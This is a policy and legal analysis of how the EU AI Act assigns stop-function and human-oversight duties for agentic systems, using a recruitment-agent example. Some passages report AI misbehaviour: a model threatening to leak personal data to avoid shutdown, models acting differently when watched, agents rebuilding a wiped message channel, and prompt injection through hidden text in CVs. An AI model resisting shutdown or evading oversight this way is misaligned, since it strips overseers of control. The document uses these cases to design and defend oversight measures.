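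### Tools and sub-agents added at run time

Some agents find and connect to new tools while they work. The vendor's assessment can cover this if it defines what the agent may connect to, for example read-only databases from an approved list. Connecting to a new database on that list is then a foreseen change. If the agent may use any tool it finds online, the vendor cannot have meaningfully assessed the effects, and each new connection may be a substantial modification that no human made. Nannini and colleagues regard an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people as the provider's foundational task, and that inventory is impossible to complete for an agent with unlimited access to tools.

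Agents may also create sub-agents, temporary helpers with their own instructions. The recruitment agent might start eight of them, give each fifty CVs, and merge their rankings. Under the draft guidelines' approach to linked actions, all eight belong to the one high-risk system, even if each is arguably an AI system in its own right. Nobody has sold them or put them into service separately, and they exist only to do part of the main agent's job. The vendor is therefore the provider of the sub-agents too, even though it did not write their instructions and they may exist for only a few minutes. Its stop function has to halt all eight and prevent the main agent from starting more.

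If the agent instead passes work to another company's agent, such as a service that verifies university degrees, that company is the provider of its own product. The recruitment vendor remains the provider of the combined system if it designed the connection. If the employer added the connection, the test for adding a tool applies. Either way, the provider of the recruitment agent must provide a stop function for a system that another company partly controls.

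## What model and tool suppliers owe the agent's provider

The vendor of the recruitment agent must provide the stop function, but part of the agent runs on other companies' servers. When a recruiter presses stop, the model may still be assessing an applicant, and the email service may have thirty rejections queued. The vendor can halt that work only if those companies have given it a way to do so.

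Article 14 does not bind the companies that supply an agent's model and tools. As Gardhouse and colleagues note, Article 16(a) makes the provider of a high-risk system responsible for meeting the Act's requirements for such systems, including human oversight. A model cannot itself be a high-risk system. Hacker and Holweg (2026) point out in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* that a company can place a model on the market, but only a system can be put into service, have a deployer or need a conformity assessment. A company that makes a model and also sells a high-risk agent built on it has the duties of both a model supplier and a high-risk system provider.

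The agent's provider therefore has to rely on the written agreement with its suppliers that Article 25(4) requires, and on the documentation that Article 53 requires from the makers of general-purpose models. The makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce the risk of people losing control of those models.

### The written agreement

Article 25(4) covers any third party that supplies an AI system, AI model, tool, service, component or process for a high-risk system. As amended in July 2026, it requires this supplier and the system's provider to specify in writing the "necessary information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance". These must be enough for the provider to comply fully with the Act, including Article 14. An agreement is inadequate if the model company promises documentation but no way to cancel a request, and the provider cannot build a working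 stop without one.

The duty binds both parties, but the Act sets no minimum terms, does not provide for what happens if they fail to agree, and does not oblige anyone to sell. A provider that cannot get what it needs has to find another supplier or design the agent to work without that supplier's help. The agreement must reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so the provider cannot insist on a function that no comparable service offers. Trade secrets are a weak reason for refusing a cancel command, because the command reveals nothing about how the model works.

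In the example, the paragraph covers the model company, the suppliers of the email and calendar tools, and the company whose own agent verifies degrees. The employer's mailbox is a harder case because the email company has a contract with the employer and may never have heard of the vendor, yet it supplies a service that the agent uses. The agreement will often consist of the standard terms the vendor accepted when registering to use the email company's interface. The Act does not require individual negotiation, so those terms can be enough if they cover what the vendor needs.

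An agent that finds new tools while it works will use them before its provider can sign a contract with their suppliers. Unless a tool is exempt as open source, the provider will then be using it without the agreement that Article 25(4) requires. This is another good reason to restrict the agent to an approved list of tools.

A model company whose terms prohibit using its model for recruitment can refuse to serve the vendor. If it serves the vendor anyway, the prohibition does not release it from Article 25(4).

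Before the amendment, the paragraph mentioned general-purpose models only in its open-source exemption, and its list of what suppliers provide did not include AI models. In April 2026, Hacker and Holweg criticised a related gap in Article 25(2), which requires a system's original provider to help whoever becomes its new provider. Negotiators had dropped the makers of general-purpose models from that duty. An employer that turned a general-purpose agent into a recruitment agent would have to meet the data governance requirements for a model that someone else had trained, which Hacker and Holweg thought almost impossible. They proposed extending Article 25(2) to model makers.

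The legislators instead added AI models to the list in Article 25(4), which solves only part of the problem. Because the employer has become the provider of a high-risk system, it now needs an agreement with the model company. But Article 25(4) leaves the details to the parties, whereas Article 25(2) lists documentation, known failure modes and test access. The employer usually has no contract with the model company, since the platform company buys the model. The proposal would still help such an employer.

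### Open-source suppliers

Article 25(4) exempts third parties that offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence. If the vendor builds its orchestration software on a library released under such a licence, its maintainers do not have to make an agreement with the vendor. The vendor has to find out for itself whether the library can interrupt a task that has already started.

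The exemption does not cover general-purpose models. A company that publishes such a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, needs an agreement with every provider that builds a high-risk system on it, although it may not know who they are. Standard clauses in the licence might be the only practical solution. But the vendor least needs a supplier's help with stopping these models, because it can run them on its own computers and end the process there. If the vendor rents a published model from a hosting company, that company supplies a service and needs an agreement with the vendor too.

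The amendment leaves it slightly unclear whether the exemption covers specialised open-source models, such as one that only extracts dates from CVs. The main rule now lists "AI model" separately from "components", and the exemption mentions only components, so someone could argue that no model is exempt. The better reading is that specialised models are exempt, because there would be no reason to exclude general-purpose models from the exemption if it covered no models.

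### Template contracts

The AI Office may develop and recommend template terms for these contracts, which the Act calls "voluntary model terms". It is unclear whether the Office had published any by early December 2026. The amendment replaced only the first part of Article 25(4), so the passage on templates still refers to suppliers of tools, services, components and processes and does not mention AI models. The AI Office could reasonably treat a model as a component for this purpose.

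Templates would help small vendors most, since they have little chance of changing a large model company's contract. A supplier could still refuse to use the templates, but it would have a harder time arguing that a cancel command goes beyond the state of the art if the AI Office's template included one.

### Terms that a stop function needs

Article 25(4) does not mention stopping. For the recruitment agent, an agreement that supports the vendor's stop function would need most of the following terms:

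| Term | Supplier | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| A command that cancels a running request and confirms that it has ended | Model company | The model keeps working after the recruiter has pressed stop |
| A reply that distinguishes a cancelled request from a failed one | Model and tool companies | The orchestration software tries the task again |
| A way to revoke the agent's credentials, with a maximum delay | Tool companies | A part of the agent that missed the stop command keeps sending emails |
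| A way to cancel actions that the tool has accepted but not yet carried out | Email and calendar companies | Scheduled rejections go out the next morning |
| A report of which actions succeeded, failed or remain uncertain | Tool companies | Recruiters do not know which applicants have received an email |
| Priority for stop commands over usage limits | All | The supplier rejects the command because the agent has used up its quota |
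| A test environment | All | The vendor discovers a fault during a real emergency |
| Notice before any of these functions change | All | An update disables the stop function |

Hacker and Holweg list error recovery among the normal tasks of orchestration, including detecting a tool failure and restarting the task with a new strategy. This is useful when a calendar is briefly unavailable, but if the agent mistakes a cancelled request for a failed one, it could restart work that the recruiter has just stopped.

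The agent uses digital keys (credentials) to access tools. If the vendor uses one key for all its customers, revoking it halts every employer's agent, so the agreement should allow a separate key for each customer. The vendor may also need another key that the agent cannot use, because revoking the agent's access could otherwise prevent a recruiter from cancelling emails still in the queue.

The vendor can design its system to depend less on suppliers. If it keeps the rejection emails in its own queue and passes them to the email service one at a time, a stop leaves at most one email with that service. The vendor can also have the orchestration software discard anything the model returns after the stop. If the model still finishes its answer, that wastes some money but does little other harm, because the discarded text triggers no emails.

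This does not work if the model company also runs tools on its own servers. Some requests let a model search the web or run programs before it returns anything to the vendor, and discarding the final answer does not stop those actions. The vendor needs a cancel command that stops the tools as well as the text, or it has to switch the tools off.

### Documentation for general-purpose models

Article 53(1)(b), which already applies, requires the maker of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their systems. The documentation must help them understand what the model can and cannot do and comply with their own duties under the Act.

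Annex XII sets the minimum content, which includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, architecture, size and licence, the format and maximum length of its inputs and outputs, and information about its training data. The items closest to a stop function cover how the model interacts with outside hardware and software and the technical means needed to integrate it, but a model maker could complete every item in the annex without mentioning cancellation.

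The vendor could argue that it needs more than Annex XII lists, because that list is only a minimum and the documentation must enable the vendor to comply with Article 14. The argument is fair for information about the model's behaviour, such as how reliably it follows an instruction to stop. It is weaker for the cancel command, which is part of the service that runs the model and can differ between two cloud companies offering the same model. The agreement under Article 25(4) is a better place to cover that command.

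Teichmann describes how the model's documentation feeds into the system's documentation, so gaps in the first can carry over into the second. The model's documentation may not cover prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in the material an agent reads manipulate it. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* criticises the Act for listing familiar attacks on AI systems but not this one. The criticism is somewhat overstated, because Article 15 also mentions inputs designed to make a model err, which could include hidden text in a CV. The vendor should still ask how often the model obeys such text, since Annex XII does not specifically require a figure.

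Some suppliers owe no documentation under Article 53(1)(b):

- **Makers of smaller models.** The Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model is 10²³ arithmetic operations in training, together with an ability to generate language, images or video. A specialised model for reading CVs may fall well below it.
- **Makers of open-source models.** Article 53(2) exempts them if they publish the weights and certain other information, unless the model poses systemic risk. They still need an agreement under Article 25(4).

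The vendor does not take on the model maker's duties by connecting tools, writing prompts or adding a searchable archive of old applications. Hacker and Holweg report that, under the Commission's guidelines, it normally becomes a model provider only if it changes the model's weights using about a third of the computing power that went into the original training. Most companies that build agents stay far below this threshold.

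### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the Act also requires makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. The voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* sets out how. A model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

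Recital 41 of the July amendment states that codes of practice do not grant a presumption of conformity with the Act, contrary to what Gardhouse and colleagues write about the Code. Companies can still rely on a code that has passed the official assessment to show that they comply.

The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This sounds close to Article 14, and the Code also takes agents into account. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, signatories must use tests that bring out what a model can do in practice, including with tools and surrounding software attached. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a brief from the Canadian AI institute Mila,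 Nugteren adds that model makers must evaluate collusion and poor coordination between agents.

The signatory also models how harm could occur, estimates its likely extent and decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin for uncertainty. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Safeguards can include further training, limits on access and a gradual release.

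Gardhouse and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment that produced the kind of behaviour such tests are meant to find. Anthropic placed its model Claude in a simulated workplace with access to internal emails. Claude learned from the emails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the plan. A recruitment agent with access to the company mailbox might also come across emails about switching it off.

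A vendor has good reason to ask for the results of loss-of-control tests, because a model that tends to resist shutdown needs tighter limits on its tools. But good results alone don't justify leaving out a stop function that works independently of the model, partly because models can behave differently when they expect monitoring, according to evidence that Gardhouse and colleagues also cite.

None of this gives an employer a stop function. The Code concerns risks on the scale of the whole EU market, and one company's agent sending 150 wrongful rejections is unlikely to qualify. Even if the model is controllable, the orchestration software around it can keep sending emails. The maker can take the model offline, or the Commission can have it withdrawn from the market, but either step would also stop agents that employers have no problem with, and some might halt in an unsafe state. The recruiter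 needs to stop one agent, at a time the recruiter chooses, and leave its applications in order.

### Three proposals for dividing the duties

The Act's text assigns responsibility for the stop function clearly enough, but it leaves the suppliers' share to contracts. Three proposals differ on how to decide the size of that share.

*Ahead of the Curve*, a June 2025 report by Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet for the non-profit The Future Society, maps measures for governing agents onto the Act's articles. A summary of Staes-Polet's talk *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* says that responsibility extends across the value chain, but that model providers bear a particular share because of their expertise and resources. Oueslati also co-wrote the article by Gardhouse and colleagues, which builds on the report. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that model makers can prevent some problems,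 such as the reproduction of sensitive training data, more reliably than agent developers can individually. But they accept that model makers cannot foresee every risk that arises once someone combines their model with particular tools.

This approach makes sense for a model's tendency to resist interruption, which the vendor can hardly train away. It helps less with the rest of the stop function, because the model company does not know which emails are in the vendor's queue or what should happen to 150 unranked applicants.

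Teichmann proposes four principles for allocating duties, which place responsibility on those who control the relevant part of the AI, can foresee the harm, benefit from the AI, and can act. For unclear cases, Teichmann suggests asking who controls the matter and can address it. If a request keeps running on the model company's servers after a stop, the model company has that control and capability, so it should provide a cancel command. The vendor controls the queue and the order in which the parts shut down, and the employer decides who may press the button.

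Foreseeability favours holding the vendor mainly responsible, because it chose the tools and knows how they fit together. The benefit principle helps little here because all the companies profit from the agent. Teichmann also uses the control principle to assign human oversight under Article 14 mostly to the deployer, because the deployer can intervene while the system runs. This is right about using the stop button, but Article 16(a) makes the provider responsible for ensuring that the system has one.

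Hacker and Holweg want oversight to shift towards the orchestration layer, where agents divide up tasks, share information and call on other systems. They considered a new legal category for widely reusable "base agents", with duties like those for general-purpose models. One example is an agent that evaluates people, which other companies could build into products for hiring, university admissions or medical triage. They concluded that the new category was not very urgent, because existing law already covers much of the risk. For high-risk agents, they instead propose rules or official guidance that would set minimum review intervals, define what the overseer has to check, and require a record of the results.

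Hacker and Holweg are right to place the duty to stop the agent at the orchestration layer, because the orchestration software is normally the only part of the agent with a record of everything in progress. A model company sees only a series of requests, and an email company sees only a series of messages. If the base agent for evaluating people came from another firm, that firm would supply an AI system under Article 25(4), and the recruitment vendor would need a way to halt it from its own orchestration software. The vendor would still need its suppliers' help, because a cancel command works only if the supplier has built something to receive it.

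## Stopping a layered agent step by step

Suppose a supermarket chain is using the recruitment agent to hire cashiers and has set it to send rejections without approval. At four in the afternoon, a recruiter notices that nobody with a career break has scored well, and presses stop. These invented numbers describe the agent at that moment:

- It has received 400 applications and ranked 250 of them.
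- It has sent 180 rejection emails.
- Another 30 rejections are queued. The vendor's own queue holds 20, and the email service has accepted the other 10 for delivery at eight the next morning.
- The remaining 40 ranked applicants are still in the running.
- Two sub-agents are working through the 150 applications that have no rank yet.

The stop signal should go straight from the button to the orchestration software, which checks the recruiter's login and halts the agent without any input from the model. Perez describes an agent that received such commands as ordinary messages. It shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed their display name to match the owner's. A recruitment agent built that way might also follow commands from an applicant.

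### The model and the orchestration loop

When an agent "sends an email", its model only writes a request to send one. As Perez points out, the email isn't sent until a program with access to the mail account carries out the request. The vendor can therefore halt the agent while the model is still writing.

The orchestration software works in a loop, passing each tool's result back to the model for the next step. The stop has to break this loop first, so that the software makes no new calls to the model or the tools.

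The vendor controls this layer, but it may have built the loop on someone else's framework. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) compares the built-in controls of seven agent frameworks and protocols. LangGraph lets an operator cancel a run, although a tool call may already have started. OpenAI's Agents SDK can cancel a run immediately or after the current turn, but some kinds of tool carry on until they finish. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received a message continue to work on it. CrewAI has limits on time and on the number of steps, but no stop command. A vendor that uses CrewAI has to write its own, because killing the program could lose the record of which emails have gone out.

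The model company may still be generating text for the two sub-agents. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem on the servers that run models. After a server aborts a request, leftover output and unfinished work can still reach the application. The paper's system, from the chip company NVIDIA, gives each run a separate permission to publish output. To stop a run, it withdraws this permission first and frees the memory later. In replays of recorded interruptions of coding agents, no obsolete output got through.

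The recruitment vendor can follow the same order. It first marks both runs as ended, so its software ignores anything they return, and then asks the model company to end the computation. The vendor's right to a working cancel command depends on its supplier agreement, because the Code of Practice for general-purpose models does not cover emergency stops, as Gardhouse and colleagues note.

A capable agent may also try to resist a halt, so none of these steps should depend on the model's cooperation.

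### Tool calls already running

When the recruiter presses stop, the software may be passing an email to the email service while another company's tool checks a degree certificate. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common technical standard. Under this standard, a tool server should stop working on a request when it receives a cancellation, but it may ignore the cancellation if the work has finished or cannot be cancelled.

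The rules for long-running jobs are weaker still. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* extension, the server must acknowledge a cancellation but "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The job can therefore keep running and end as completed. The tool supplier can agree by contract to do more than the protocol requires.

The extension also lets the agent's software delete its own record of a job as soon as it has sent the cancellation. That is harmless for a weather lookup, but the recruitment vendor needs to know whether each email went out. Its software should keep checking the job's status until it is final. Until then, the recruiter's screen should show "stopping" rather than "stopped". If a tool never responds, the screen should list that action as uncertain.

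An agent can also send an email while the stop command is in transit. In the main tests by Zhan and colleagues, one in a hundred commands to the busiest site took about 2.3 seconds or longer. An agent that sends one email a second could send two more in that time.

Their system reduces the problem with a gateway that every outside action must pass through. The gateway rechecks the agent's permission immediately before each action, and a software lock prevents it from processing a stop command and an action at the same time. Each email is therefore sent before the stop command takes effect or not at all, which also makes the record reliable.

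### Sub-agents

The vendor's software should first prevent the main agent from starting new sub-agents, then cancel the two that are running. If it cancels them first, the main agent may treat the cancelled work as a failure and start replacements. In some systems, the software must also find each task and cancel it separately. For example, A2A, a protocol that agents use to communicate, has a command to cancel one task but none to cancel them all.

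Stopping only the sub-agent that made a mistake may achieve nothing. Zhan and colleagues tested this with three agents in a smart home, where a planning agent gave an assistant a faulty schedule for a desk lamp. The alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work. Blocking the planner's output at that point left the number of wrong lamp commands at 13 per run, the same as with no intervention, because the assistant had already read the schedule. In the recruitment agent, one sub-agent might write in a shared file that career breaks suggest unreliability. If the vendor halted only that sub-agent, the other could keep applying the note.

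The vendor also has to deal with the file, or the next sub-agent will read it. Zhan and colleagues report that OpenAI had a comparable problem in July 2026. It halted tests in which agents were exchanging messages without permission, and wiped the place where they exchanged them. Within two days, newly started agents had built another one.

### Scheduled jobs and credentials

Tasks an agent has scheduled and instructions it has sent can still take effect after it is halted, and Perez says a clean stop must close each of them in turn. In the example, ten rejections are waiting at the email service. The vendor's server may have a job that resumes ranking at midnight, and the calendar service may send interview reminders in the morning.

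The vendor can delete its own midnight job, but only the email service can cancel the ten rejections. If the service has no automatic way to cancel them, someone has sixteen hours to reach its support staff.

Revoking the agent's credentials prevents any process that the earlier steps missed from sending email, because it no longer has access to the mail account. Revocation does not recall the ten emails that the service has already accepted, so someone has to cancel those with a separate key.

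The vendor can revoke the keys it manages, but the chain's IT department may control access to the company mailbox. A recruiter's stop button will not cut off the agent's access to that mailbox unless the two companies have set this up in advance. Nannini and colleagues recommend giving an agent credentials only for the action it is about to perform. Stopping the agent then mostly means issuing no more credentials.

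### A safe state for the recruitment agent

In machinery law, a safe state roughly means that the hazard is over and will stay over until a deliberate restart. For the recruitment agent, this could mean five conditions:

- **Nothing further goes out.** The software holds the 30 queued emails. It does not delete them, because they show what the agent was about to do.
- **Unfinished and doubtful rankings are marked.** The 150 applications without a rank count as "not assessed". The 250 ranked ones are "under review", including the 40 still in the running, because the recruiter now has a reason to distrust them all.
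- **The agent has no access** to the mailbox, calendar or applicants' files. The recruiters keep theirs.
- **The records are intact.** They show which emails went out, which did not and which are uncertain, and they preserve the agent's notes as they were at the time of the stop.
- **A named person is in charge.** This person decides what happens to the held emails, who needs to be told and when the agent may restart.

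The last condition is easy to neglect because it has nothing to do with software. If the agent has already booked an interview for nine the next morning, the halt leaves that booking in place, and somebody has to be there to meet the applicant. If the recruiter who pressed stop goes home at five, a colleague needs to know that they are now responsible. The halted state also becomes less safe over time. Holding 150 applications overnight does little harm, but after three weeks of silence some applicants will have given up or taken other jobs.

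### Halting and undoing

Even a halt that works perfectly does not undo the 180 rejection emails already sent. Dealing with everything the agent has done or started takes three techniques. Cancellation prevents or ends an action that is not yet complete, such as sending the 30 queued emails. Rollback restores a saved earlier state, such as the applicants' records before the agent ranked anyone. A compensating action is a new action that at least partly makes up for an earlier one.

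*POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risks from tool-using agents, traces compensating actions to the "saga", a pattern from database theory that Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987. A saga divides a long process into steps and gives each step a compensating action, which the system can run if a later step fails.

Which technique works depends on the original action. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes:

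| Class | Example in recruitment | What anyone can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent, which here means that it changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a CV | Nothing to undo |
| Reversible | Writing a rank in an applicant's record | Restore the previous entry |
| Compensable | Sending a rejection | Send a correction |
| Irreversible | Deleting the only recording of an interview | Nothing brings it back |

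A sent email is only compensable, not reversible, because a copy is on a server that neither the vendor nor the employer controls, and the applicant may have read it. An "undo send" button works only because the mail program waits a few seconds before sending. A correction adds a second message without removing the first, and it comes too late for an applicant who has turned down another interview in the meantime.

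Rollback can even make things worse. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines it as returning to an earlier checkpoint and running compensating actions for effects that have already occurred. If the vendor does only the first part, the agent loses its record of what it did, but the effects remain. LangGraph, for example, can return to an earlier point and run every later step again. If the vendor took the recruitment agent back to before the first rejection and let it continue, the agent could email the same 180 people a second time.

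Some systems automate the compensation. *POLAR* describes SagaLLM, which prepares compensating actions when it sets up a workflow, and STRATUS, which has an undo agent that keeps a stack of past actions and reverts them. Automatic compensation is useful when an agent breaks a server configuration, but it is a bad idea after someone has stopped a recruitment agent, because an agent that sends 180 corrections on its own initiative is still acting after the stop.

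The corrections also require judgement, since many of the 180 rejections may have been right. Rereading them at three minutes a file would take nine hours. The chain could write to all the rejected applicants the next morning to say that it is reviewing its decision, but it would then have to reject some of them again. That is unpleasant, though probably better than leaving a wrongly rejected applicant to look elsewhere.

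The employer may not have to repeat all the agent's work. Zhai and colleagues tested a method for changing an agent's instructions partway through a task. It finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instruction, undoes or compensates for that action and everything after it, and keeps the earlier work. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, the results were about as good as after a complete restart, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps. The recruitment agent would benefit less, because each rank depends on the other applicants' scores. It could keep the text it had extracted from the CVs but would have to rank everyone again.

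Vendors can estimate before a sale how much their agents will do that nobody can undo. Zhai and colleagues propose a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's tools that are idempotent or reversible. If the recruitment agent has tools for reading CVs, searching old applications, writing ranks, booking interviews and sending emails, the first three qualify and the ratio is 0.6. This is a rough guide because it ignores how often the agent uses each tool. An email tool that has sent 180 rejections counts the same as a booking tool that has made two appointments. An employer would learn more from the number of emails the agent can send before anyone is likely to notice a fault.

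### Who has to do each step

The table shows who is responsible for each step, from building the button to restarting the agent. "None" means that the AI Act does not require the step, though other laws, such as discrimination law, may.

| Step | Who does it | Basis in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Build a control that halts the whole agent | Vendor | Articles 14(4)(e) and 16(a) |
| Give a recruiter the authority to use it | Employer | Article 26(2) |
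| Press stop | Employer, through the recruiter | None for an ordinary stop; Article 26(5) requires suspension if use may present a risk |
| End the model's current computation | Model supplier | Written agreement under Article 25(4) |
| Break the loop, ignore late replies and cancel the sub-agents | Vendor | Article 14(4)(e) |
| Hold the 20 emails in its own queue and delete the midnight job | Vendor | Article 14(4)(e) |
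| Cancel running tool calls and the 10 scheduled emails | Tool suppliers | Written agreement under Article 25(4); none for exempt open-source tools |
| Revoke the agent's keys | Vendor | Article 14(4)(e) |
| Withdraw access to the company mailbox | Employer | None, unless the instructions for use require it |
| Mark rankings as unfinished or under review | Vendor | Article 14(4)(e), if "safe" covers fundamental rights |
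| Keep the logs for at least six months | Vendor and employer, each for the logs it controls | Articles 19 and 26(6) |
| Put a named person in charge | Employer | None |
| Reopen wrongly rejected applications and write to the applicants | Employer | None, although Article 14(4)(d) requires the vendor to make reversal possible |
| Authorise a restart | Employer | None |

The Act covers the halt quite well but has much less on what follows, and nearly all the work after a stop falls to the employer. The vendor can fill some of these gaps through its instructions for use, for example by requiring a named manager to take charge after a stop and contact affected applicants within two days.

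### The objection that agents are neither legible nor reversible

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this kind of control is hard to establish for agents. In their view, Article 14(4) rests on two naive assumptions: that overseers can understand an agent's behaviour in real time, and that halting the agent or reversing its actions is technically feasible. They add that someone must specify in advance which events trigger a kill switch, which is often impossible when an agent works in new situations. A rollback needs a clearly defined safe state, which may not exist once the agent has done something irreversible.

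The point about triggers is true of automatic switches but much weaker for a button, because the recruiter only had to notice the problem with career breaks, not predict it. The recruitment agent can also meet all five conditions for a safe state after sending 180 emails, because none of them requires restoring an earlier state. Halting this agent is therefore feasible if the suppliers do their part.

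The argument about legibility is harder to answer. Nobody can follow two sub-agents as they read 150 applications in a few minutes, but a chart of scores by group may be enough for overseers to "duly monitor" the system and detect anomalies, as Article 14(4)(a) requires. However, the chart shows only the patterns someone chose to measure, so the recruiter would have no reason to press stop if the system had a bias nobody thought to check for.

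*Article 14 at runtime* (2026), a post on a European Commission forum, proposes checking each consequential action while the agent runs. Software would permit the action, refer it to a person or refuse it, and record the reason. Article 14 contains no rule that oversight must work at the level of single actions, although the post, which also promotes a tool for such checks, claims otherwise.

In the post's example, reading, exporting and deleting data may each be harmless, but together they look like theft, so the software has to check the sequence as well as each action. A commenter replied that the first question should be why anyone gave the agent all three permissions. That is good advice for the recruitment vendor, whose agent doesn't need to delete applications.

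### Approval before irreversible actions

The best way to deal with actions that are hard to reverse is to intervene before they happen. Nannini and colleagues argue that reviewing irreversible actions afterwards, including emails to third parties, is insufficient if their irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk. They recommend a confirmation step before such actions. If the supermarket chain had switched on approvals, a recruiter would have had to approve each rejection before it was sent. Some of the 180 might still have gone out, because recruiters can approve without reading.

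Approval fits point (d) of Article 14(4) well, because an unsent email is easy to disregard. It does not satisfy point (e), because after an email was refused, both sub-agents would keep ranking applicants by the same faulty method and rejections would pile up in the queue. The agent would therefore still need its stop function.

Whether a recruitment agent needs approvals at all depends on the provider's risk assessment, as Nannini and colleagues read the words "appropriate and proportionate".

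The vendor also has to identify which actions are irreversible, which can be difficult when systems are connected. Recruitment agents often work with an applicant-tracking system, the database in which an employer manages its vacancies. An agent can change an applicant's status to "unsuccessful" and later change it back, but if the database automatically emails everyone with that status, the first change sends a rejection that no recruiter has approved and that can't be unsent. The vendor therefore has to classify each action by its effects in every connected system.

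Gardhouse and colleagues warn that requiring approval also takes away some of the independence that makes an agent useful. A day's delay seldom matters in recruitment, but their objection still largely applies to an agent that trades shares within seconds, because waiting for approval would defeat the purpose of using one.

### Holding one action while the rest continues

Overseers may hesitate to use a stop that always halts everything. Nannini and colleagues propose that the software track which planned actions depend on each other. If an action needs a person's approval, the software suspends only the work that depends on its result and lets the rest continue. After the person decides, the software checks the suspended actions against current information before carrying them out.

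Zhan and colleagues built and tested Airlock, a system that works on a similar principle. It records what each agent has read. When an alert identifies faulty data, Airlock traces where the data went and blocks only the affected work. In the main tests, no faulty actions got through after the alert, and Airlock preserved 68 to 96 percentage points more of the unaffected work than other methods that also let none through.

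It did much worse in a stress test with 63 agents. The central record fell behind by tens of seconds, and only 1 of 22 runs was free of faulty actions after the alert. The main tests also gave the system the true source of the fault, whereas a recruiter usually sees only a symptom, such as an odd shortlist.

Selective holding would suit some faults in the recruitment agent. If the chain is also hiring pharmacists, a corrupted job description for cashiers need not interrupt the pharmacist search. Applications for the same vacancy are harder to handle separately, because removing one applicant changes the rank of everyone below.

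This method is poorly suited to the fault with career breaks. Tracing follows data from one agent to another, but both sub-agents use the same model and the same scoring instructions. If the model or the instructions cause the fault, each sub-agent can make the same mistake without receiving anything from the other. The software would treat the two branches as healthy and independent and let both continue.

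The vendor must also decide which outputs can do harm. The smart-home test protected only device commands. Airlock's more selective mode blocked every wrong lamp command, but in each run the assistant still gave about 33 answers based on the faulty schedule after the late alert. A recruitment agent with the same settings would stop sending emails but keep showing recruiters discriminatory rankings. Those rankings influence who gets a job, so the vendor has to block them too.

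Under Article 14(4)(e), holding one branch counts as intervening "in the operation" of the system but not as interrupting it, because the rest keeps running. The better reading of the article suggests that overseers must be able to do both. If so, the vendor can offer selective holding only in addition to a full stop. The recruiter in the example needs the full stop because at four in the afternoon nobody knows how many of the 250 rankings are wrong.

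## Whether human overseers stop systems in practice

In the example, the recruiter noticed the fault and pressed stop. It is too early to know how often overseers will do the same under the Act, because the oversight duties do not apply yet. For now, the evidence comes from reported AI incidents, usage data from coding agents, and experiments in which people checked an AI's suggestions or actions. Most of it is discouraging. The systems in the incident reports usually kept running, and people who had to approve one action after another missed most of the dangerous ones. However, people who work alongside an agent do interrupt it, and they interrupt it more as they gain experience.

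### What stops a harmful system

Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms in which an AI system played a necessary part. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 of them to develop the questions and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, read the reports on the other 1,400. Each model independently recorded whether the AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Where their answers differed, Perez either decided the case personally or applied rules fixed in advance. The AI was incidental in 187 incidents, which left 1,213.

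No stop occurred in 972 of these incidents, or about 80%. Perez counts only interruptions, so withdrawing a system after the harm is complete does not count as a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but the incident still counts as one without a stop.

Institutions made most of the 241 stops. Companies withdrew or suspended their own systems in 76 cases, public agencies or governments ordered a stop in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34. In 2020, for instance, an Italian court held that Deliveroo's algorithm for ranking its riders was discriminatory and had to change. Only 32 stops came from a technical cut-off inside the system, the mechanism closest to a stop button.

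The 80% is a share of reported incidents, not of all the occasions on which somebody should have stopped an AI system, so it does not show that stop buttons seldom work. The database will miss many of the successes, because there may be nothing to report when an overseer halts a system before it does damage. It also favours recent and visible harms, such as deepfakes.

The two models agreed on what, if anything, had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Perez also rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen mainly because they were hard or important, and changed five, which shows that both models can make the same mistake. Still, the main result is fairly stable, since 82.6% of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically had no stop.

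### Unused stops and missing ones

In 340 of the 972 incidents in which the system was not stopped, somebody could have stopped it. In the other 632, there was no means of stopping the system, although one could have been provided. Perez found no incident in which the system could not have been stopped even in principle.

Of the 632 missing stops, 506 were due to a lack of legal or institutional authority and 126 to a lack of technology. An example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that American courts used for years to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Journalists documented its racial skew and defendants challenged it. Switching it off would have been technically easy, but no institution had the job of suspending it.

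If a company could have shut down its own system but had no legal duty to, the stop can be classed either as available but unused or as missing because the law did not require one. The two models disagreed on this distinction in 273 of the 972 incidents. Where no other rule decided the matter, Perez counted the stop as available but unused, so the figure of 340 may be too high.

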